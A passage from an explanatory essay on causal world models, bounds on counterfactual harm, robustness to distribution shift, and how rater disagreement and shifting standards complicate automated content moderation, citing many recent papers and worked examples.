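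A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a program flags patients as ill or healthy and scores 1 for a correct flag and 0 for a wrong one. It receives a description of how the population has changed, but no information about individual patients. It will answer "ill" whenever the chance of illness is above 50%. To find the original rate of illness p, a researcher can describe a population in which a share q of patients are as before and the rest have been made ill. The chance of illness is then qp + (1 − q). She varies q until the answer changes. If it changes at q = 0.625, then 0.625p + 0.375 = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

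She can then repeat the procedure for a population in which everyone is made to smoke. If the answer now flips at q = 0.833, the rate of illness among people made to smoke is 0.4. If forbidding smoking gives a different rate, smoking must be a cause of illness. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the general argument as an induction that works backwards from the utility to its causes, then to their causes. It fails only in finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

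In the theorem, as in the example, the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, since coping with unannounced shifts is at least as hard and so requires at least as much knowledge. More restrictively, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the utility. That allows diagnosis but excludes most decisions about treatment, and so most of the actions for which harm matters.

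Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction by extending the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment. They also apply it to sequences of decisions by agents that see only part of their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals. These agents' behaviour still leaves some causal relations undetermined, and an agent that looks only one step ahead needs no model of how its environment changes.

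*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that agents can't avoid this kind of learning by acting at random. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that someone tells the agent which environment it is in, so whatever the agent knows about the environment must be in its memory of what it has seen and done.

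### From the theorem to harm avoidance

These theorems give a necessary condition for robustness, not a method for training a robust agent. An agent without a good causal model must do badly under some local intervention, but it may never encounter that intervention. Richens and Everitt also stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. For example, a classifier can't handle changes in both inputs and labels without learning whether the task is causal or anti-causal, and its data may not be enough to determine this.

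An agent can also learn a causal model without a causal training method. Richens and Everitt cite a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, yet formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training data.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models that were given the correct causal diagram with models that weren't. With the same training data and a full view of the environment, the models with the diagram did no better out of distribution. The diagram did help when the models could see only part of the environment or when the environment's layout changed.

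A larger problem is that the causal model in the theorem may not be enough to identify counterfactual harm. Richens and Everitt suggest that capable agents will have a causal model that can support formal definitions of harm, but a causal Bayesian network gives only the probability of each outcome after each action. For the two treatments, it would contain the figures 50%, 80% and 80%, which a trial already provides. An agent could use the network to identify the harm only if the network also included the traits that determine each patient's outcome, such as the allergy. The agent would then have to cope with changes in those traits too.

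A causal model also doesn't determine what an agent values. The converse theorem implies that an agent can use the same model to pursue any goal defined over the model's variables, including a harmful one. An agent with a negative λ in the formula U − λh seeks out harm, and it would need just as good a model as an agent that avoids harm.

### Putting bounds on harm

Although experiments can't generally determine how many people an action harms, they can limit the possibilities. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest limits that the data allow when each outcome is simply good or bad:

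E[max{0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X)}] ≤ share harmed ≤ E[min{μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X)}]

Here μ₀(X) and μ₁(X) are the recovery rates without and with treatment among patients with characteristics X, and E averages over all patients. If 90% of a group recover untreated and 80% recover with the drug, the drug must harm at least 10% of them. It can't harm more than 20%, because only 20% die after taking it.

Better information about patients narrows the range. Suppose a blood test sorts the patients in the earlier example into two equal groups, with untreated recovery rates of 90% and 10%. Kallus's formula then gives these limits:

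| Information available | Share harmed by treatment 1 | Share harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results only | 0 to 20% | 0 to 20% |
| Trial results and the blood test | 0 to 7% | 5% to 15% |
| Trial results and a perfect test of who would recover untreated | 0 | 10% |

The answers in the last row are exact because the test makes the untreated outcome certain. Kallus proves that exact answers are possible only if, within almost every group of similar people whose treatment would change, at least one option has a certain outcome. This condition is hard to meet for a drug, and probably harder for a chatbot's advice.

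Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a reliable causal model could use the upper bound on harm in place of the true harm. This cautious approach keeps the agent within the chosen ratio of harm to benefit. But with only the trial results, the upper bound is 20% for both treatments, so the agent can't tell them apart.

People who audit an agent face a similar limit. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. An observer who watches the agent can then bound how much harm it expects its decisions to cause, but generally can't find the exact amount. If the observer knows that part of the environment will change but not how, the agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

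### Whether the unrealised outcome should count

Some statisticians reject the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a doctor gives a treatment whose expected result, based on what is known about the patient, is worse than that of no treatment. Trials can measure interventionist harm, and neither treatment in the example causes it if the doctor knows nothing more about the patient.

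Avoiding counterfactual harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose an improved version of treatment 2 kills 15% of patients instead of 20%. Its recovery rate rises to 85%, and it harms 7.5% of patients. With λ = 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, below treatment 1's 0.8. The agent therefore chooses treatment 1, and 50 more patients in every 1,000 die. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that, in general, more people die under such a policy. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and defend traditional decision theory, which considers only the outcomes that actually occur.

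Supporters of the counterfactual approach object that a treatment can lower the average death rate and still kill some patients. In an example from Mueller and Pearl, a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points, but they show that it harms some people by combining the trial data with records of patients who chose their own treatment. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer that the same combined data show interventionist harm among patients who would not have chosen the treatment.

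The two definitions agree more closely as doctors learn more about their patients. With the perfect test described above, giving treatment 2 to someone who would recover anyway lowers her chance of recovery from 100% to 80%, which is harmful by either definition. Recording the characteristics that predict a bad reaction is therefore a safer use of a developer's effort than building a counterfactual model that nobody can check.

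### Choosing the default

Even people who accept counterfactual harm disagree about the baseline for measuring it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) consider a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the calculated harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. They propose using a default utility instead, which in their examples is often what the person could reasonably expect. An action is harmful if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative could have led to a better one.

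Their tipping example shows how much depends on this choice. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips and depend on them, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure and the waiter's utility for the money are the same in both places.

Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the right thing to do. Someone who asks whether the drug itself harmed the patient can compare it with no drug, whatever the guidelines recommend. They also offer a counterexample to defining harm by a default utility. Alice decides to keep her golf clubs, not knowing that Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding one. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility after being robbed. But then the definition implies that Alice harmed him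 too, since giving him a club would have prevented the robbery.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure harm against the best available alternative, capped at the default utility. Richens and colleagues object that this makes treatment 1 harmful, because some patients it fails to save would have survived on treatment 2. If survival is the default, a simple average over the patients in Richens and colleagues' model gives both treatments a harm of 0.16, so the measure misses the difference between them that the example was meant to capture.

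The choice of which alternative actions to consider can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash. If the car's only other option was the crash, it harmed Bob, but its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have escaped unhurt. The formal model shows that they disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle who is right.

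A chatbot that answers questions about drug doses raises the same problem. A refusal can never be harmful if the default is to refuse, but it can be if the default is the answer a pharmacist would give, because the refusal may leave someone worse off than that answer would. Data about the effects of drugs cannot settle which default is right, and people may disagree about it, as a later section discusses.

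### Policies that need only stable effects

An agent needs much less than a full causal model if the aim is only to choose the action with the best average result. Earlier methods for carrying policies over to new environments assume that the whole distribution of outcomes, given certain features, stays the same. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, prove that a weaker condition is sufficient under suitable assumptions. They call it *effect-invariance*. The effect of an action must stay the same, but the baseline may change:

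Eᵉ[Y | x, a] = bᵉ(x) + τ(x, a)

The effect τ is the same in every environment e. The baseline b can vary between environments but doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the best effect is the right choice in all of them.

Suppose a forum can hide an abusive comment or show a warning. On one forum, an abusive comment leads to an average of 10 complaints if moderators do nothing, 8 if they show a warning and 6 if they hide the comment. On an angrier forum, the figures are 25, 23 and 21. A model that learned to predict complaints on the first forum would predict 15 too few on the second, but hiding the comment is still the best action.

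Saengkyongam and colleagues test for effect-invariance directly from data, without needing to know the causal graph. This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which applies to agents that cope with every local intervention. A policy that has to cope only with changes in the baseline doesn't need a model of everything else.

Effect-invariance doesn't help with counterfactual harm, since both treatments in the medical example raise recovery by the same 30 percentage points. It also fails if the effect changes, for example if users of the second forum repost abusive comments after they are hidden.

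## The case for ordinary training on varied data

A predictor that uses only stable relationships throws away cues that work most of the time. Defenders of ordinary training argue that this helps only if those cues fail badly and often enough. The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) add that real changes are rarely arbitrarily large, so a predictor built to withstand any change is less accurate than it could be under the changes that actually occur.

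### How often a cue must fail

The three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, makes it possible to calculate the trade-off. With every noise variance equal to 1, the equations are

Y = X₁ + N₁ and X₂ = Y + N₂

where X₁, N₁ and N₂ are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary least squares then gives each feature a weight of ½. While nothing changes, its prediction misses Y by

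Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = (N₁ − N₂)/2

so its mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The invariant rule predicts X₁ and misses by N₁, which gives an error of 1.

Now suppose the link from Y to X₂ reverses sign, so that X₂ = −Y + N₂. The ordinary rule misses by

Y − (X₁ − Y + N₂)/2 = X₁ + 1.5N₁ − 0.5N₂

and its error is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. The invariant rule's error is still 1.

Ordinary training therefore gains 0.5 when the link holds and loses 2.5 when it reverses. If a reversal has probability p, the two rules have the same average error when

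0.5(1 − p) + 3.5p = 1

which gives p = 1/6. Ordinary training is better on average if the chance of a reversal is below one in six.

A reversal is also an unusually harsh change. If X₂ becomes pure noise with variance 1, the ordinary rule's error is 1.5 and the break-even point rises to one in two. If the link only weakens, the ordinary rule has the lower error until the link has lost about 62% of its strength.

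In practice, enforcing invariance may reduce accuracy more than this. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that invariance penalties can raise training error so much that accuracy falls in both old and new environments. It proposes minimizing the penalty only among models with the lowest training error. In the three-variable example, only the ordinary rule qualifies, but a large neural network can often reach the same training error in many ways, so the penalty can still affect which model is chosen.

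### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Suppose Y is the amount of harm, and an error counts ten times as much when the prediction is too low. This alone leaves the break-even point at one in six. Each rule predicts too low as often as too high, so all four errors count 5.5 times as much on average.

A sensible developer would add a safety margin to the predictions. If she chooses the margin that minimises weighted error in training, the ordinary rule gets a smaller margin because it is more accurate in training. After a reversal, that margin is too small. The break-even point falls to about 12% when a missed harm is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, and to about 5% when it is weighted a hundred times as heavily.

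The threshold moves much further if the two rules make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the invariant rule's extra errors in normal times are all false alarms, and the other rule's extra errors after a reversal are all missed harms. If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is where 0.5(1 − p) = 25p, or one in 51.

But discarding a cue can also cause missed harms. A moderator that ignores a slur because its meaning varies will let more abuse through on every forum where people use it with hostility. If these missed harms are the more serious errors, and a reversal only adds false alarms, the break-even point is two in three. Treating missed harms as more serious therefore favours invariance in some cases and ordinary training in others.

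### Cues that stand in for missing causes

The three-variable example also flatters the invariant rule by letting it see every cause of Y. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study what happens when one cause is hidden. In their example,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

where every term has variance 1 and the predictor can't see C₁. X is not a cause of Y, but it carries information about C₁. The errors below follow from these equations, for predictors trained before anything changes.

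| Change in the new environment | Error using C₂ only | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| The average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| The noise in X gains a variance of 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

When the hidden cause shifts, the predictor restricted to a true cause does much worse than the one that also uses a non-causal cue. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example where the true causal coefficient predicts worse than least squares, no matter how far the hidden variable shifts. If the moderator can't see whether a writer belongs to the group a slur targets, words such as "we" and "us" could be worth keeping as clues, even if they don't affect the label directly.

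Zuo and Wang propose using unlabelled data to decide separately in each environment whether to use X. If X has become noisier, for example, its variance rises and its correlation with C₂ weakens. Their program learns from many training environments which of these signs mean that X is unreliable. It improved on fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, though the gain in one, predicting income from census data, was small. The method needs some training environments in which X was unreliable. It also can't work when two shifts look the same in the inputs but require different features.

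### Protection against shifts of limited size

Anchor regression, which gives extra weight γ to each environment's average error, is a compromise between the causal predictor and ordinary least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate it with data from two batches, marked A = 1 and A = −1, and a hidden variable H:

X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise

The true effect of X on Y is 1. Since H raises both X and Y, least squares overestimates the effect at 5/3, while anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 9/7. The table shows the resulting errors when an outside force shifts X in new data.

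| Shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5 |

Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the smallest worst-case error for shifts of up to √5 (about 2.2). The causal coefficient does better than it only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied the method to 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They also built a version that uses decision trees. When this version predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a day ahead, a suitable γ reduced the squared error by around 1% on four databases and by around 3% at a Chinese children's hospital, whose patients were the least like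 those in training. These gains are small, but on some databases a model trained only on local patients would need about twice as many of them to match the improvement.

It is hard to choose γ before seeing the new hospital. The usual approach is to hold out each training database in turn and see which γ works best. This typically gave values between 1 and 4, which were too small for the most unusual hospitals. A developer who uses anchor regression therefore still has to guess how large the next shift will be.

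*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) makes a different compromise, requiring only part of the relation between features and label to stay the same. For example, raters on a new forum might be stricter overall but react to the same things in a comment. In simulations where the label mechanism changed, the method outperformed both ordinary training and earlier invariance methods. The method still assumes that the stable part is exactly the same everywhere.

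### A few labelled cases from the new setting

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by labelling a few cases from the new setting. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask whether causal knowledge still helps once developers have those labels. In their set-up, causal knowledge provides a list of feature sets that might be invariant. The developer trains one predictor on each set using the old data, then uses the new labels to choose among the predictors.

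They prove for linear regression that this works if the best candidate's error in the new setting is lower than the others' by more than roughly

log(number of candidates) / number of labelled cases

Causal knowledge helps only if the candidates differ enough in error for a few labels to show which is best. When there are two candidates and their errors are closer than this, no algorithm can reliably match the better one. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of labels, which grows with the number of features.

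Their example has two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. One symptom behaves the same way in both patient populations, while the other and both causes shift by t. A predictor that uses only the causes has an error of 1. Adding the stable symptom reduces this to 1/2. Using all four variables gives an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three until t reaches about 1.2.

At t = 1, the best two candidates differ by 0.06, so separating them would take about 18 labels, ignoring constants in the theorem. At t = 3, they differ by 0.83, and the same formula gives one or two labels. Causal knowledge is therefore hardest to use when a wrong choice makes the least difference.

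Kostin and colleagues tested their procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarising filters and sensors. Its causal structure is known. They trained on three settings and tested on a fourth with a strong shift. Ordinary training on the first three settings had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction (ICP). The new procedure reached a low error with only a few labels. But this was a favourable test, because the shift was large and the physics stayed the same.

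In a second experiment, on gene activity, ICP accepted no set of features, probably because so many other genes were unobserved. The procedure therefore had to start from all 512 subsets of nine genes, as it would with no causal knowledge.

A model trained on enough local labels doesn't need data from elsewhere. For five of the databases in the intensive-care study, Londschien and colleagues estimate that the outside data was as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. It added nothing once a hospital had data from around 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. At the children's hospital, the outside data was only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for two of the four prediction tasks. A platform that can afford to label several thousand comments from a new forum may gain more from those labels than from any method designed to work without them.

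### Whether enough data removes the problem

The one-in-six calculation assumed that the training data contained no reversals. If the link between Y and X₂ instead reverses in half of the training data, X₂ has no overall correlation with Y, so ordinary least squares gives it a weight of zero and produces the invariant rule. If the link reverses in a sixth of the data, the weights are 0.83 for X₁ and 0.26 for X₂. On new data with the same mix, the average error is 0.83, compared with 1 for the invariant rule.

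This is a small example of the scaling argument. Once the data show a misleading cue both holding and failing, ordinary training gives it only as much weight as is warranted. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves a related result for new environments that only change the weights of groups already present in training. In the paper's model, ordinary training or a noisy variant has the best possible worst-case guarantee.

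Evidence from large models supports the argument's claim about data more than its claim about model size. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, measuring worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst). One test had a single misleading cue. In another, models had to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object could mislead them.

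| Rank correlation with | Overall accuracy on ImageNet | Worst-group accuracy, one cue | Worst-group accuracy, two cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Data quality also mattered. On the test with two cues, models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. However, the two averages come from different sets of models.

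Training on varied examples of misleading cues can even help models handle unfamiliar ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that models trained further on one collection of such cues became more accurate on cues left out of that training. They became less accurate on ordinary images, but adding ordinary examples to the training greatly reduced this drop.

More data can also introduce new false cues. *When More is Less* (2023) describes adding a second hospital's data to a medical training set and then testing on that same hospital, where the added data should help most. Worst-group accuracy often fell, which the paper attributes to spurious correlations created by combining the data. For example, if one forum is much more abusive than another, a moderation model trained on both can learn to treat the first forum's slang as a sign of abuse.

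The main reply, which Lopez-Paz gives, is that new environments keep appearing. Even a fixed list of twenty yes-or-no cues, combined with a yes-or-no label, defines about two million groups, many of which may never appear in training. People also coin new slurs and reclaim old ones, and those who want to evade a moderator look for wording it has not seen.

Invariance methods have the same problem. They can discard only cues whose reliability varied among the training sources, so they will keep a cue that was reliable in all of them but becomes unreliable after release.

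## The case that social harms have no fixed mechanism to learn

Advocates of invariance and defenders of ordinary training disagree about which cues a model should keep, but both usually assume that people everywhere apply the same standard of harm. Invariance methods build this assumption into their goal. For classifiers trained with a standard loss, Lopez-Paz writes the goal as

Y ⊥ E | φ(X)

where φ(X) stands for the features that the model extracts from a comment and E for the comment's environment. Someone who already knows the features should learn nothing more about the label Y from hearing which forum the comment came from.

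Insults, slurs and other social harms may have no features that meet this condition. The *label mechanism*, the process by which people or policies label a case harmful or harmless, can differ between communities, change over time and shift in response to the moderator.

### Two forums that disagree about a slur

In a hypothetical example, forums A and B have the same mix of comments. Their raters agree about threats and ordinary comments but disagree about a slur that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed.

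| Kind of comment | Share of comments | Toxic according to A's raters | Toxic according to B's raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Reclaimed slur | 45% | 20% | 70% |
| Other | 45% | 5% | 5% |

A predictor is invariant only if, in every group of comments it treats alike, the same share is toxic on both forums. The three kinds of comment can be grouped in five ways, and none meets this condition.

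| What the predictor distinguishes | Group that differs | Toxic share on A | Toxic share on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | Slurs | 20% | 70% |
| Slurs from the rest | Slurs | 20% | 70% |
| Threats from the rest | Non-threats | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Other comments from the rest | Threats and slurs | 33.6% | 74.5% |
| Nothing | All comments | 20.8% | 43.3% |

The third row shows the result of dropping the slur feature because its link to the label is unstable. Posts with slurs make up half of the non-threats, so the toxic share of non-threats is the average of 20% and 5% on A, and of 70% and 5% on B. Dropping the unreliable cue worked for the moderator that had learned to react to mentions of a group, because the attack explained the label, but here the slur is part of what the raters are judging.

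Invariant causal prediction would return no causes in this situation. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both forums would give comments containing slurs a 45% chance of being toxic, which is wrong for both forums. If the moderator deletes only comments with a chance above 50%, it would leave up every comment containing a slur, including those that B's raters consider toxic, which make up almost a third of all comments on B.

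But a single fixed mechanism with a hidden cause could produce the same figures. Suppose raters on both forums call the slur toxic 10% of the time when a member of the targeted group writes it and 90% of the time when an outsider does. If outsiders write an eighth of the slur comments on A and three-quarters of those on B, the toxic shares are 20% and 70%. A model given the writer's group membership could then be invariant. The case against a fixed mechanism therefore needs evidence that communities still label comments differently when their raters have the relevant facts.

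### Different judgments of the same text

When people label the same material differently, a change in the inputs can't be the reason. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked 123 raters in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After discarding 19 careless raters, they had 104 judgments of each conversation, plus a label from in-house safety experts. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". A classifier that copied the experts perfectly would therefore be 66% accurate when measured against the majority label.

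Some of this gap may have little to do with harm, because a rater's overall verdict counted as "unsafe" if she objected on any of 16 questions, some of which covered political opinions and the promotion of brands. Disagreement is probably rarer in everyday conversations, where nobody is trying to provoke the chatbot.

Some disagreements about harm follow group membership. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States rated 6,822 posts about eight groups that are frequent targets of abuse. Each post received six ratings, half from members of the group it was about. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders tended to see more harm than members did in posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, and less in posts about Asian people. A developer couldn't correct for this by making the classifier stricter or more lenient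 for every group.

However, the raters were judging whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, and an outsider can be wrong about that. If so, there is something fixed to learn, and the members' ratings are the best evidence of it. Suvarna and colleagues take this view. They trained a model on the members' labels, and it outperformed OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5% on held-out posts.

This solution works better if the members agree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 raters from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities. The raters judged posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs.

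The raters also judged whether they would report each post if its writer belonged to the group and if the writer didn't. Group membership was the hidden cause in the invented example, yet even with it specified, agreement was only 0.18 for writers inside the group and 0.15 for outsiders. In interviews, seven of the raters described personal histories that help explain the differences. The sample was small and drawn from networks of AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that it represents these communities. The posts also came with little context, so other hidden causes, such as the writer's intention or audience, could still account for some of the disagreement.

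The raters' own beliefs also matter. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and then fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. The table shows how each attitude correlated with rating those five as offensive.

| Attitude of the rater | Correlation with finding the posts offensive |
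|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 |

A correlation of −0.51 means that racist beliefs account statistically for about a quarter of the variation between raters. A platform could therefore change its labels just by hiring raters from a different pool. The rater's race made less difference. On a five-point scale, the average rating of these posts was 3.85 among Black raters and 3.59 among white raters. Attitudes also mattered much less for harmless posts in African American English, where no correlation with the ratings reached 0.1. But in a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, conservative raters gave higher racism scores to posts in African American English containing a reclaimed slur.

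Even people who share a language and culture may not share a standard. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, a 2026 evaluation of chatbots in Arabic, asked native speakers to rate how culturally appropriate the replies were. Each of the 50 most disputed replies received both the lowest possible score and the highest, and the raters nearly always gave coherent reasons. For example, three people gave scores of 1, 1 and 5 to an answer about whether a man can marry two women at the same time, because they disagreed about how closely such an answer should examine religious law. These 50 cases were the most extreme, so they don't show how common such disagreement is.

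### Standards that change over time

Communities also revise their standards. Chance and colleagues describe how American entertainment in the early 2000s treated a homophobic slur as casual language until campaigning and the greater visibility of queer people led the public to reconsider it in the mid-2010s. A moderator trained on labels from the earlier period would have learned a standard that many people later rejected.

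Written policies can change suddenly. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 50,000 posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Twenty professional moderators sorted posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk. A policy revision with new exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts, although the posts stayed the same.

After the policy revision, a fine-tuned language model's average precision (the share of posts assigned to a level that belonged there) fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. Its average recall (the share of posts at each level that it found) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. Even a perfect copy of the old policy would have classified only 80% of the posts correctly under the new one. A developer could treat the two policies as two environments, but an invariant predictor could then keep only the verdicts that the exemptions didn't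 change.

A standard can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how people spot fake identity cards, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which participants sorted dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some of the purple ones blue. Their idea of a threatening face widened in the same way. If raters of comments behave like this, they will label milder remarks as toxic once a moderator removes most of the abuse.

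The drift can go the other way. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells, observers are typically more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, and the direction of the shift can depend on whether they get feedback after each judgment. Either effect is a problem for Schölkopf and colleagues' argument that P(Y|X) is stable in a causal task, because a human rater's threshold apparently can depend on how common different inputs are. These effects were found with dots, faces and blood cells, though, and could be much smaller with forum comments.

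### People who adapt to the moderator

The changes to the standard described so far come from outside the system, but using a moderator also changes how people behave. In *strategic classification*, people alter their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier. *Performative prediction* is the broader idea that using a model changes the data it later receives. If the model has parameters θ, users produce data from a distribution D(θ). Retraining on that data gives new parameters θ′, and users then produce data from D(θ′).

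Suppose 1,000 comments a week on a forum mention plums, and 20 of them are toxic. Trolls also post a slur there 200 times a week. When the moderator starts deleting the slur, the trolls write "plums" instead. Now 220 of the 1,200 weekly comments with the word are toxic, so the toxic share has risen from 2% to 18%. Older data from other forums couldn't have revealed this change, because the moderator caused it.

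The fact that users adapt to moderation is partly a reason to use causal features. A troll can easily swap one word for another, but can get past a moderator that really detects attacks only by no longer attacking people, which is the goal of moderation. But a program has to recognise attacks from words, and users can change what the words mean.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews field studies of how users respond to moderation. In one, posts with warning labels received more engagement than posts without them, though the labelled posts may have been more provocative to begin with. Other studies found that the effect of the same measure varied substantially between users and over time. Such variation is a problem even for policies that rely only on effect-invariance. But these studies measured what users did rather than what raters considered harmful, so they support the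 weaker claim that moderation changes its own data, not the claim that it changes the standard of harm.

### Separating description from judgment

Defenders of a fixed mechanism can reply that the harm label mixes what an act does with how people value it. A model could learn the effects of acts from many communities and leave the values to a separate component that is easy to replace.

Some moderation systems already have a similar structure. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model turns a video or image into a written summary, and a second, text-only model applies the platform's policy to the summary. When the policy changes, developers retrain only the second model.

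Lu and colleagues' system, CaseLaw, doesn't retrain anything. It works like a court that follows precedent:

1. A model writes a structured description of each new post, with its main claim, its topic and six to eight suspicious passages quoted word for word.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 past decisions.
3. Each of these cases votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the new post. If none is, a person decides.
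4. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases in the library.

After the revision, the fine-tuned model's precision fell by 12 points, while CaseLaw's fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. The comparison is somewhat biased in CaseLaw's favour because its library contained the new labels. If the revision affected the library as much as the rest of the data, people had relabelled about 8,000 of its cases.

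The description isn't entirely neutral either, because the model selects passages by their estimated relevance to moderation risk and may leave out details that matter under a future policy. The test covered one revision in one subject area, and the revision mostly concerned exceptions to rules that the model could already describe.

Separating a post's content from its rating under a policy is also easier than separating its effects from how people value them. A reclaimed slur might amuse readers on forum A and hurt readers on forum B. Its effects would then differ between the forums, and a model of effects would have the same problem as a model of labels. A mechanism that included the words, the writer, the readers and their history might be the same everywhere, but most of that information is missing from a comment.

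Sap and colleagues' results suggest that people disagree about both parts. The belief that hate speech harms its targets is about effects, while the belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted is largely about values. The two beliefs correlated about equally with the ratings, but they may also be correlated with each other, so the results don't show how much each contributes. Still, better evidence about effects would probably not make the raters agree fully. Someone would also have to choose a baseline, as when calculating counterfactual harm. A developer would need to find out how a new community's members react to a comment and which reactions they will tolerate.

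### Supplying the community or the policy as an input

A simpler repair is to include each comment's source in the model's input. In the two-forum example, a predictor given the forum's name can correctly predict 20% for slurs on A and 70% for slurs on B. The condition Y ⊥ E | φ(X) then holds trivially, because φ(X) includes the environment. But the predictor has only stored a separate estimate for each forum, so it has none for forum C.

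A few labels may be enough if C resembles one of the forums in the training data. Suppose raters on C label ten slur comments, and the developer treats C like B if they call at least five toxic, and like A otherwise. If the true rates are 20% on A and 70% on B, this rule picks the wrong forum less than 5% of the time in either case. It works less well if C has its own standard, or if its members disagree as much as the raters in Chance and colleagues' study. The model could then learn what share of members object to a comment, but someone would still have to decide how many objections justify deleting it.

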